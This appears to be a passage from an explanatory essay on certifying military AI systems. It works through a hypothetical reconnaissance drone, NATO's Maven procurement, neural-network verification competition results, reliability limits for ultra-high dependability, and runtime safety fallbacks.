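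The main objection to a process standard is that it encourages box-ticking. A team learns which documents the auditor wants and produces them, perhaps after making the decisions the documents are supposed to inform. An auditor can make this harder by picking a few risks at random and tracing each to a test result and a change in the product. In the drone's case, the auditor would ask what happened after someone recorded the risk of poor light. If the only result was a postponed test, the auditor could refuse the certificate until the company ran the test or warned its customers.

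A process standard also sets no minimum performance. Requiring every project to choose its own threshold only partly solves this, because a project can choose an easy one. The standard would be more useful to buyers if it also required an independent person to approve the threshold and the developer to disclose the measured results for each condition. A system could still be certified against an easy threshold, but buyers would be able to see, for example, a 20% miss rate at dusk if someone had measured it.

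### Who certifies, and for how long

The drone's developers know the classifier best but want it to pass. A separate office in the same agency has less at stake, although its head may answer to the person who promised to deliver the drone by spring. A private auditor works outside that hierarchy but often depends on fees from the company it audits. A national authority has neither problem but may not have enough experts.

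JSP 936 recommends that large or ethically risky projects have an independent way of checking ethics, but does not require it, because the document uses "should" for recommendations. The person who manages ethics on a project may also hold another job, such as safety manager, if they are competent and independent enough. This is sensible when qualified people are scarce.

Certificates also need rules for when they end. These would be reasonable rules after the developers retrain the classifier:

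| Evidence | What happens |
|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The team updates any answers that have changed |
| Process certificate | It stays valid if the company followed its process |
| Product certificate | It lapses until the new version passes its tests |
| Assurance case | The reviewer reopens each claim that relied on the old version |

Under EASA's guidance, moving even an unchanged model to different hardware requires an analysis of which objectives developers must check again. The FAA's first approvals will focus on models that don't change after deployment.

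A certificate can also become out of date even if the drone hasn't changed, for example when an enemy adopts new camouflage. Richard and colleagues therefore treat the use of an AI agent as a decision that officials must keep renewing, and recommend making someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A named officer could be required to suspend the drone's certificate when its miss rate rises or the army moves to a new region. Otherwise, everyone might notice the decline and assume that someone else was dealing with it.

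### Recognising another Ally's certificate

Testing the same drone separately in several countries would be wasteful. In 2024, the Pentagon's Matthew Johnson hoped to avoid this by aligning allies' processes. Breaking Defense quoted him as saying that if another country had certified a model through an aligned process, "we may not have to run it through our process". He also hoped that confidence in each other's certification would help allies connect their systems quickly in combined operations.

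Civil aviation shows that regulators can use each other's certification findings. American and European regulators both accept a jointly written standard for aircraft software, and an agreement between them helps each use the other's findings. Bezzecchi and colleagues warn that without similar agreement on machine learning, manufacturers may have to do the work twice, and the cost could keep some useful systems off the market. But the two regulators work from a standard both can read, and they certify aircraft that fly in much the same airspace, whereas NATO has no public certification standard for AI and its Allies fight in different terrain.

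JSP 936 requires the responsible British officer to be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy, including through a statement of ethical assurance. Britain doesn't promise automatic recognition. In November 2024, the ministry was supporting the Board's work on a certification standard, which it described as still in development, and planned to use the results in later versions of its own rules.

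If Allies shared their miss rates for each condition, the drone's buyer could apply its own threshold instead of accepting the seller's verdict, and test only the conditions the seller left out. The two governments would have to trust each other, because an enemy could use a table of the conditions in which a classifier fails to choose when to attack. Allies might share such tables as classified documents but would be reluctant to publish them.

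### Buying finished software

Buyers of commercial AI often have less information than the army in this example. CETaS (2024), a British research centre for technology and security, found that AI from outside suppliers exposes national security bodies to opaque supply chains, insufficient ethical checks and weak security testing. JSP 936 requires the same confidence in bought AI as in the ministry's own. It warns teams that they may have to fill gaps in the evidence themselves, and advises them to negotiate access to data, algorithms and models. A year later, the senior officers still reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms.

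NATO's purchase of the Maven Smart System is a much larger case than the drone. *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), an announcement by the NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA), confirms that the agency completed the purchase from the American company Palantir on 25 March 2025. Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations, will use the software's large language models and other machine learning to combine intelligence, support targeting and planning, and speed up decisions. The agency acquired the system six months after outlining the requirement, and expected the command to start using it within 30 days of the announcement.

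Sylvia, an analyst quoted in RUSI's *Nato acquires AI military system from Palantir* (2025), called that speed "insane by defence standards". Sylvia said that buying, certifying and deploying software typically takes years, and by then it is often out of date. In March 2026 a senior officer told Janes (2026) that NATO was introducing the system in all its operational headquarters.

In its announcement, the agency promises that commanders can use AI "safely and securely", but it doesn't mention NATO's six principles, a self-assessment or a certificate. Someone may still have reviewed the system, because a short announcement could easily omit a review and NATO might keep the results secret. A NATO agency bought Maven, so the system falls within the part of the alliance that must follow the Board's certification standard once the standard exists. Outsiders can't tell whether Maven has been through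 any of the four kinds of check.

NATO did give one public reason for confidence. A representative of its military headquarters told Janes (2025) that Maven was already "active and proven" in nine NATO countries. Experience in use can reveal problems that a test plan missed, but its value as evidence depends on what those countries used the system for, which versions they had, and whether anyone counted the errors. For example, if nine armies used the road-check drone only in daylight, their experience would not show how well it works at dusk.

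Maven is also harder to certify as a single product because it combines many AI applications and NATO plans to use it to adopt new models. A certificate for the whole platform could show that Palantir controls access and records changes, but not that a newly added model identifies vehicles correctly. NATO could instead require a separate assurance case for each important use, with a stricter one for suggesting targets than for summarising reports. The contract would need to give NATO notice of model changes, the right to run its own tests on each new version, and a way to return to the previous version if the new one failed.

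## Whether certification can verify a learned component

A certificate is only as good as the checks behind it, and a sceptic can argue that no check of a learned component reaches the property that matters. For the road-check drone, that property is finding the vehicles of an enemy who is trying to hide them. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Verification compares a system with a specification.
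2. Nobody can fully specify "a vehicle" in terms of pixels.
3. Tests cover only the conditions the testers sampled.
4. Opponents change the conditions.
5. Therefore, no certificate verifies the property that matters.

All four premises are largely true, but each one rules out only some kinds of evidence.

### Specifying a vehicle

The first premise follows from the definition of verification. The second is also correct, but a test doesn't need a definition in pixels. A team that parks 74 vehicles at recorded positions knows the right answer for each. The requirement to miss at most 4% of vehicles is about lorries on a road, and people can settle doubtful cases with a list, which might include a trailer without a tractor and exclude a burnt-out wreck.

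To prove that the classifier flags every vehicle, someone would first have to write a formula that picks out, from all possible images, the ones that show a vehicle. An army that had such a formula could use it instead of the classifier. The second premise therefore rules out proving that the classifier does the whole task, but not measuring its performance or proving something narrower.

Some learned components avoid the problem because their inputs are already meaningful quantities. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. A prototype used 45 small neural networks, each taking five numbers that describe the aircraft's situation and scoring five possible turn instructions. Engineers can write requirements directly in terms of those numbers, such as "if the other aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, never advise that no turn is needed".

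### What a formal proof covers

*Formal verification* proves mathematically that a system has a property for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. *Reluplex* (2017) introduced a method that could do this for the ACAS Xu prototype, whose networks were about ten times as large as those earlier methods could handle. They were still tiny, with 300 neurons each. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original checks took between seconds and days, and that some never finished.

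In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. A tool settles a question by proving the property or by finding a counterexample, which is an input that breaks it. The tools proved 139 properties and found counterexamples to the other 47, so a quarter of the properties were false for the network tested.

For an image classifier, researchers usually try to prove that no image within a distance e of a given image gets a different label. The distance is normally the largest change to any single pixel. Let x₀ be the original image, c its label, and f_k(x) the score that the network gives label k for an image x. The property is:

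f_c(x) > f_k(x) for every other label k and every image x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ e at each pixel i

A toy classifier shows how a proof works. Suppose it takes two pixels as input, a lorry's roof with brightness 0.6 and its shadow with brightness 0.2. It subtracts the shadow from the roof, replaces any negative result with zero, doubles the result and subtracts 0.3. If the score is above zero, it reports a vehicle. Here the score is 2 × (0.6 − 0.2) − 0.3 = 0.5, so it reports a vehicle.

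If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the roof lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and the shadow between 0.1 and 0.3. Their difference lies between 0.2 and 0.6, so the score lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Every possible score is above zero, which proves that the label stays the same for all of the infinitely many images in this range. If each pixel may change by up to 0.15, a roof of 0.45 and a shadow of 0.35 give the lowest score, −0.1, which makes that pair a counterexample.

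This method, called *bound propagation*, becomes less exact in a large network because it treats intermediate results as unrelated. If two neurons both copy the roof's brightness, the difference between them is always zero. But the method tracks only the range of each neuron, 0.5 to 0.7, so it allows for a difference of up to 0.2. Verification tools correct this by splitting the set of images into smaller sets and repeating the calculation for each, which can take too long.

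### The 2026 competition results

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams worked on 16 main sets of questions in 2025. In 2026, the competition had 13 tools and 24 main sets. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, or 94%. The table shows its results on some of the sets. A network's parameters are the internal numbers that training adjusts.

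| Task | Parameters in largest network | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advising aircraft (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classifying photographs (VGGNet16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Classifying small images (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classifying small images (CIFAR-100) | 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Classifying small images (vision transformer) | 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
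| Recognising traffic signs | 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

Difficulty depends on more than a network's size. The tool settled every question about the largest network, although some of them allowed only a single pixel to change. It did much worse on the vision transformers in the table, which are small but use more complicated calculations. The winner settled 63% of a set of questions that the set's designer chose to be difficult, many of which a leading tool had already failed to settle.

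In the set closest to the drone's task, the property to prove is that at least one of an object detector's boxes still identifies the same object after small changes to the image. The winner proved this in 66 of 72 cases and left the other six unsettled. However, the images were only 52 pixels wide, and the designers had replaced the main part of the original detector with a much smaller network.

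The tools can also be wrong. The winner gave one incorrect answer, and three others gave more than 50 each. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer questions, but the set's designers had removed most cases with counterexamples, so a faulty tool that always answered "proved" could have scored the same. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other sets. Ladner and colleagues eventually want tools to supply proofs that other software can check, which would also help a certification body.

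Even a correct proof shows only that the label is stable, and a wrong label, such as "van" for a shed, may be just as stable. Each proof also covers only one image, so researchers report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool can prove the label stable. The drone's team could measure this share on random test images, using the same statistics as for the miss rate.

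Training a network to be provably stable can reduce its ordinary accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks that sort small pictures into ten classes. One network, trained to tolerate changes of 2/255 of the brightness range, classified 83.5% of the pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0%. Another of the same design, trained to tolerate changes of 8/255 (about 3%), classified 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. A vehicle detector with a similar loss of accuracy would fail its 4% limit even if its stability were proven.

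### Why the proof doesn't cover fog

Fog changes an image far more than these proofs allow, and increasing e doesn't help. Suppose a dark lorry has a brightness of 0.2 and the field around it 0.5. If fog raises the lorry's brightness to 0.5, e must be at least 0.3 to cover the change. But at e = 0.15, the set already includes an image in which the lorry and field both have a brightness of 0.35, making the lorry invisible. A reliable classifier would not report a vehicle in that image, so the property is false before e is large enough to cover the fog.

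Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, conclude that the way researchers describe disturbances limits formal methods more than the mathematics does. They studied small neural networks that steer a simulated car from camera images. Instead of letting every pixel change separately, they took a clear image and a foggy one from exactly the same position and proved limits on the steering for every blend of the two:

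x(s) = x_clear + s(x_fog − x_clear), for all s from 0 to 1

The verification tool then has only one unknown, s. The same calculation can cover night or low sun if the second image shows those conditions. On one road, the calculation covered 133 camera positions in minutes, whereas testing every combination of ten strengths at each position would take 10¹³³ tests. A check limited to the conditions captured in a test campaign could pass a network whose worst steering error occurred at an intermediate strength.

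This answers part of the third premise, since a proof can cover a continuous range between two sampled conditions. But the proof covers only the blends someone has defined. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones, so a half-and-half blend doesn't match fog half as thick. Ghalan and colleagues also tried a physical formula for fog, but the steering network reacted far more strongly to the formula's images than to the simulator's fog. They left out rain because the simulator draws it partly at random, which two fixed images can't represent.

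For a camouflage net, the team could blend pictures of the same lorry with and without the net. The proof would cover only that lorry and net in that light, so it would not apply if the enemy used a different net.

### Measuring performance in bad weather

Bad weather still has to be tested, because a local proof for a sunny picture does not show how much accuracy a classifier will lose in snow. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which ordinary traffic-sign classifiers lost nearly 40% of their accuracy in heavy snow, while classifiers trained to handle such variation lost 20 to 25%.

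A team can measure a classifier's performance in each kind of weather and adjust it to suit. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines whether camera systems on cars can recover missed objects by using a different confidence threshold for each weather condition, with a statistical limit on the average share still missed and a stated increase in false alarms.

Suppose the drone's team has 200 representative flights in fog and wants the average share of vehicles missed on a new flight to be at most 4%. If lowering the threshold can only reduce misses, one standard rule is to lower it until:

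(200 × average share missed + 1) / 201 ≤ 0.04

The team therefore needs an average of at most 3.52% on those 200 flights. The added 1 allows for the worst possible result, a new flight on which the classifier misses everything. This rule limits the expected share missed, which is a weaker guarantee than the 95% confidence in the drone's requirement. It also assumes that the next flight comes from the same mix of fog, roads and vehicles as the first 200.

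### When an opponent chooses the conditions

The fourth premise is the strongest because it undermines that assumption. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, pointed out that even ordinary software's reliability depends on its environment. They knew of no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, and an enemy can deliberately create a new environment.

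Testing a classifier separately in each condition shows how far an enemy could raise its miss rate by choosing where to operate. If the classifier misses 2% of vehicles in the open and 20% under trees, an enemy who chooses between these two places can't raise the miss rate above 20%, as long as the vehicles and conditions are otherwise like those in the test.

An enemy may invent a new way to hide vehicles, such as a new type of camouflage, that a team playing the enemy did not think of, and neither detection figure would necessarily hold against it. The sceptic is therefore right that no certificate verifies detection against every possible disguise. For many decisions, though, a commander needs to know how well the drone finds ordinary traffic, or vehicles hidden by known methods, and a certificate can cover those.

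### One failure in a billion hours

Some requirements are too strict to test even without an enemy. Littlewood and Strigini cite a common requirement in civil aviation of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. If failures occur at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05 when λ is the highest rate allowed:

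T ≥ −ln(0.05) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

This is the same idea as the rule that required 74 vehicles, applied to hours of operation.

| Highest failure rate allowed | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one system running continuously |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 hours | 300 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 125 days |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | about 340,000 years |

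Running more copies at once shortens the wait for a failure, but not enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

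They also examined whether testers could save time by fixing each bug and predicting the improvement. Using data from six programs, they estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed would alone take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what a person with no prior opinion about a system's reliability should believe after it has run for t hours without a failure. They calculated that the chance of another s hours without a failure is t / (t + s). After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%.

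They applied similar reasoning to development methods, which matters for process certificates. If a method has produced n successful products out of n, the expected chance that the next one will succeed is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes, that is 11/12, or about 92%, which is far from enough to support a claim of one failure in a billion hours. They thought even this calculation was probably optimistic, because a new product may differ from the earlier ones in ways that matter.

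Using several components doesn't remove the limit either. Suppose the drone carries two classifiers, and each misses 2% of vehicles in the open and 20% of those under trees. If a tenth of vehicles are under trees, each classifier misses 3.8% overall. Trees make the task harder for both, so even if their errors are independent within each condition, both miss the same vehicle 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.2², or 0.44%, of the time. That is about three times the 0.038², or 0.14%, expected if their errors were independent overall. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment with 27 versions of a program, in which errors coincided much more often than independence would predict.

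Computers have become much faster since then. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini accepted that developers could now simulate very long tests. But they thought doubts about the test itself, such as whether the software judging the results was correct, would then matter more. The drone's team could simulate a billion foggy images, but the result would depend on how closely the simulated fog resembled real fog.

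### Weaker requirements

Many military uses don't need such low failure rates. Littlewood and Strigini observed that military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones, because advanced technology that protects people from the enemy may also be more likely to fail. If the drone passes 50 vehicles an hour and misses 4% of them, it makes two errors an hour, which is two billion times the aviation limit. The drone could still make convoys safer, since analysts without it miss twice as many.

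The table above also shows that testing can support a useful requirement for the follow mode. With ten drones flying 300 hours each, the team could show that the follow mode leads a drone across a boundary at most once in 1,000 hours.

A limit that seems acceptable for one drone may be too weak for a fleet. If an army flew 1,000 of these drones for 500 hours a year each, a rate of one crossing in 1,000 hours would allow 500 crossings a year. Littlewood and Strigini make the same calculation for aviation and find that even a rate of one failure in a billion hours gives about a 10% chance of at least one failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

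The reply also fails for systems in which a single error could kill many people. For such systems, Littlewood and Strigini advised in 2011 that people admit the uncertainty and treat the use of the system as a political decision about acceptable risk. They rejected a single numerical limit for all software, because what testers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required.

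### Claim less and add a simple fallback

A developer can often make a claim easier to verify by narrowing it. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) argues that a useful claim has to be explicit, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. For example, a developer can verify the 4% requirement for daylight but not the general claim that "the drone finds vehicles."

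The drone can enforce part of that claim itself. Ordinary software could calculate the sun's height from the time and position, and refuse to start a road check when the sun is too low. A reviewer could verify this rule completely. It would stop the army from mistakenly relying on the classifier at dusk, though it would not make the classifier any better then.

A more powerful method, called the *Simplex pattern*, pairs a complex, learned controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. A switch hands control to the simple controller whenever the learned one could cause harm, early enough for the simple one to prevent an accident.

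In the drone's follow mode, the complex controller uses image recognition to follow a lorry. The simple controller is the automatic turn away from a no-fly boundary. As before, the drone covers at most 20 metres a second and needs four seconds to turn. Suppose it also checks its position every 0.1 seconds and may be wrong about it by five metres. The switch lets the follow mode continue only if the measured distance to the boundary is at least:

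20 × 4 + 20 × 0.1 + 5 = 87 metres

If the reading is 87 metres or more, the true distance is at least 82 metres. At the next check the distance will be at least 80 metres, which leaves enough room to turn. If the next reading is below 87, the drone turns immediately. Engineers can therefore prove, without understanding the neural network, that a drone starting at least 80 metres away never crosses the boundary, whatever the image recognition does.

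The proof depends on its assumptions, which can fail. A strong tailwind could make the drone too fast, and an enemy could use false satellite signals to mislead it about its position. But a team can measure and monitor a few physical quantities such as speed and position much more easily than it can describe every possible image of a lorry.

Johnson and Butler's NASA paper, *Design for Validation*, argues that formal verification is practical only if engineers design the system to suit it. The European Defence Agency recommends that defence organisations use more *runtime assurance*, the checking of AI systems while they operate.

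The pattern works for only some functions. It can limit where the drone flies, but it can't find a lorry that the classifier has missed, because no simple, checked vehicle detector exists. The road check needs a fallback outside the software, such as treating a road with no flags as unconfirmed and sending a scout vehicle ahead of the convoy.

### Arguing about the whole system

The convoy's safety depends on whether anyone notices the hidden vehicle in time. Suppose the classifier misses 20% of vehicles under trees, the analyst spots half of those, and a scout vehicle spots half of the rest. Together they would miss 5% if their misses were independent. But all three may miss a vehicle under especially thick cover, so the team can't just multiply figures from separate tests.

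The team can measure how often the whole procedure misses a vehicle by hiding vehicles along a training road and sending convoys through. If someone reports the vehicle in time in all of 59 independent trials, the team has 95% confidence that the procedure misses at most 5% of vehicles hidden in that way. The test doesn't require a definition of a vehicle in pixels or any knowledge of the network. The result applies only to the procedure tested, so it would no longer hold if the army removed the scout to save money.

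### General-purpose models and well-defined uses

The same general-purpose model can summarise patrol reports and suggest targets, which is hard to reconcile with a principle that requires "explicit, well-defined use cases".

The principle is best read as applying to each use of a model. NATO's revised AI strategy gives some support to this reading, since it calls for more AI "use cases and specific requirements" for NATO's own organisations, in line with the principles. No list of uses could make the whole model well defined, but a single use can be, such as "list every vehicle mentioned in a patrol report of up to two pages". The team could set a limit on the share of vehicles the model leaves out, and test the model on reports it hasn't seen.

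The project would then have to keep staff within that use. A fixed form that accepts only a report and returns only a list would stop them from asking untested questions, such as which vehicle looks hostile. Some recent models also perform differently depending on how a task is framed, so testers should use the exact instructions that staff will use.

Formal verification offers little help with general-purpose models. These are usually transformers with billions of parameters or more, while the competition's winning tool left 77 of 200 questions unsettled for image-classifying transformers with at most 76,000 parameters. Verification may be more useful for small filters around a large model. One set of competition questions used small networks that classify sentences, for example to recognise when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. Tools had to determine whether the network would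 give the right answer throughout a region around a sentence and its rewordings. The winner proved this for 418 of 1,080 cases and found counterexamples for the other 662, though some of those may not correspond to any real sentence.

Restricting a general-purpose model to tested uses removes part of the reason for buying one, because its main attraction is that staff can find new uses without waiting for a developer. A reasonable compromise would be to test broad groups of low-risk uses together, such as summarising documents that the reader also has, and require separate evidence for any use that could contribute to an attack. The European Defence Agency recommends developing a standard evaluation framework for general-purpose models in defence, which suggests that it doesn't consider existing ones sufficient.

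### Faults outside the component

A component can also work as tested and still contribute to a disaster. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit a school in Minab. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission's report of 157 deaths and a Bloomberg report that the American targeting system Maven had recommended the site.

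The causes of the strike are disputed. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that outdated satellite images, flawed intelligence, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had contributed, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a person made the final decision. EconoTimes reported in October that the role of AI was still unresolved.

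These explanations describe different faults, which call for different checks. If the software mistook a school for a military building in a clear, recent image, the component was at fault, and a test of its error rate might have revealed the problem. If the software correctly processed an old record, the data were at fault. If people accepted a recommendation without checking it, the fault lay in how they used the system. A component certificate based on recent, accurate images could be correct without covering old records or careless use.

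Testable requirements could also cover some of these faults. A requirement could bar a system from recommending any target whose latest image is more than a set number of days old, and testers could check this by giving the system old images. Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The new AI checks will need their own tests, especially if they use the same outdated records as the system they are checking.

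### What kind of evidence each property allows

The table sorts properties of the drone, and of the language model that reads patrol reports, by the strongest evidence a project could realistically obtain for each.

| Strongest evidence | Property | What the evidence depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Provable | The drone turns before it reaches a no-fly boundary | Limits on speed, position error and turning time |
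| Provable | A road check can't start when the sun is too low | A correct clock and position |
| Provable, one image at a time | Tiny changes in brightness don't change the label | A correct verification tool and a small enough network |
| Measurable within an envelope | The classifier misses at most 4% of vehicles in daylight | Test flights that resemble real ones |
| Measurable within an envelope | Operators stop the drone in time | Realistic workload and false alarms |
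| Measurable within an envelope | The language model lists the vehicles in a patrol report | Fixed instructions and representative reports |
| Only argued for | The classifier finds vehicles under camouflage nobody has tested | Judgement about what an enemy could invent |
| Only argued for | A catastrophic failure happens less than once in a billion hours | Assumptions that no feasible test can confirm |
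| Only argued for | The team's list of harms is complete | The experience of the people who wrote it |
| Only argued for | Staff will not use the system for another purpose | Training, supervision and discipline |
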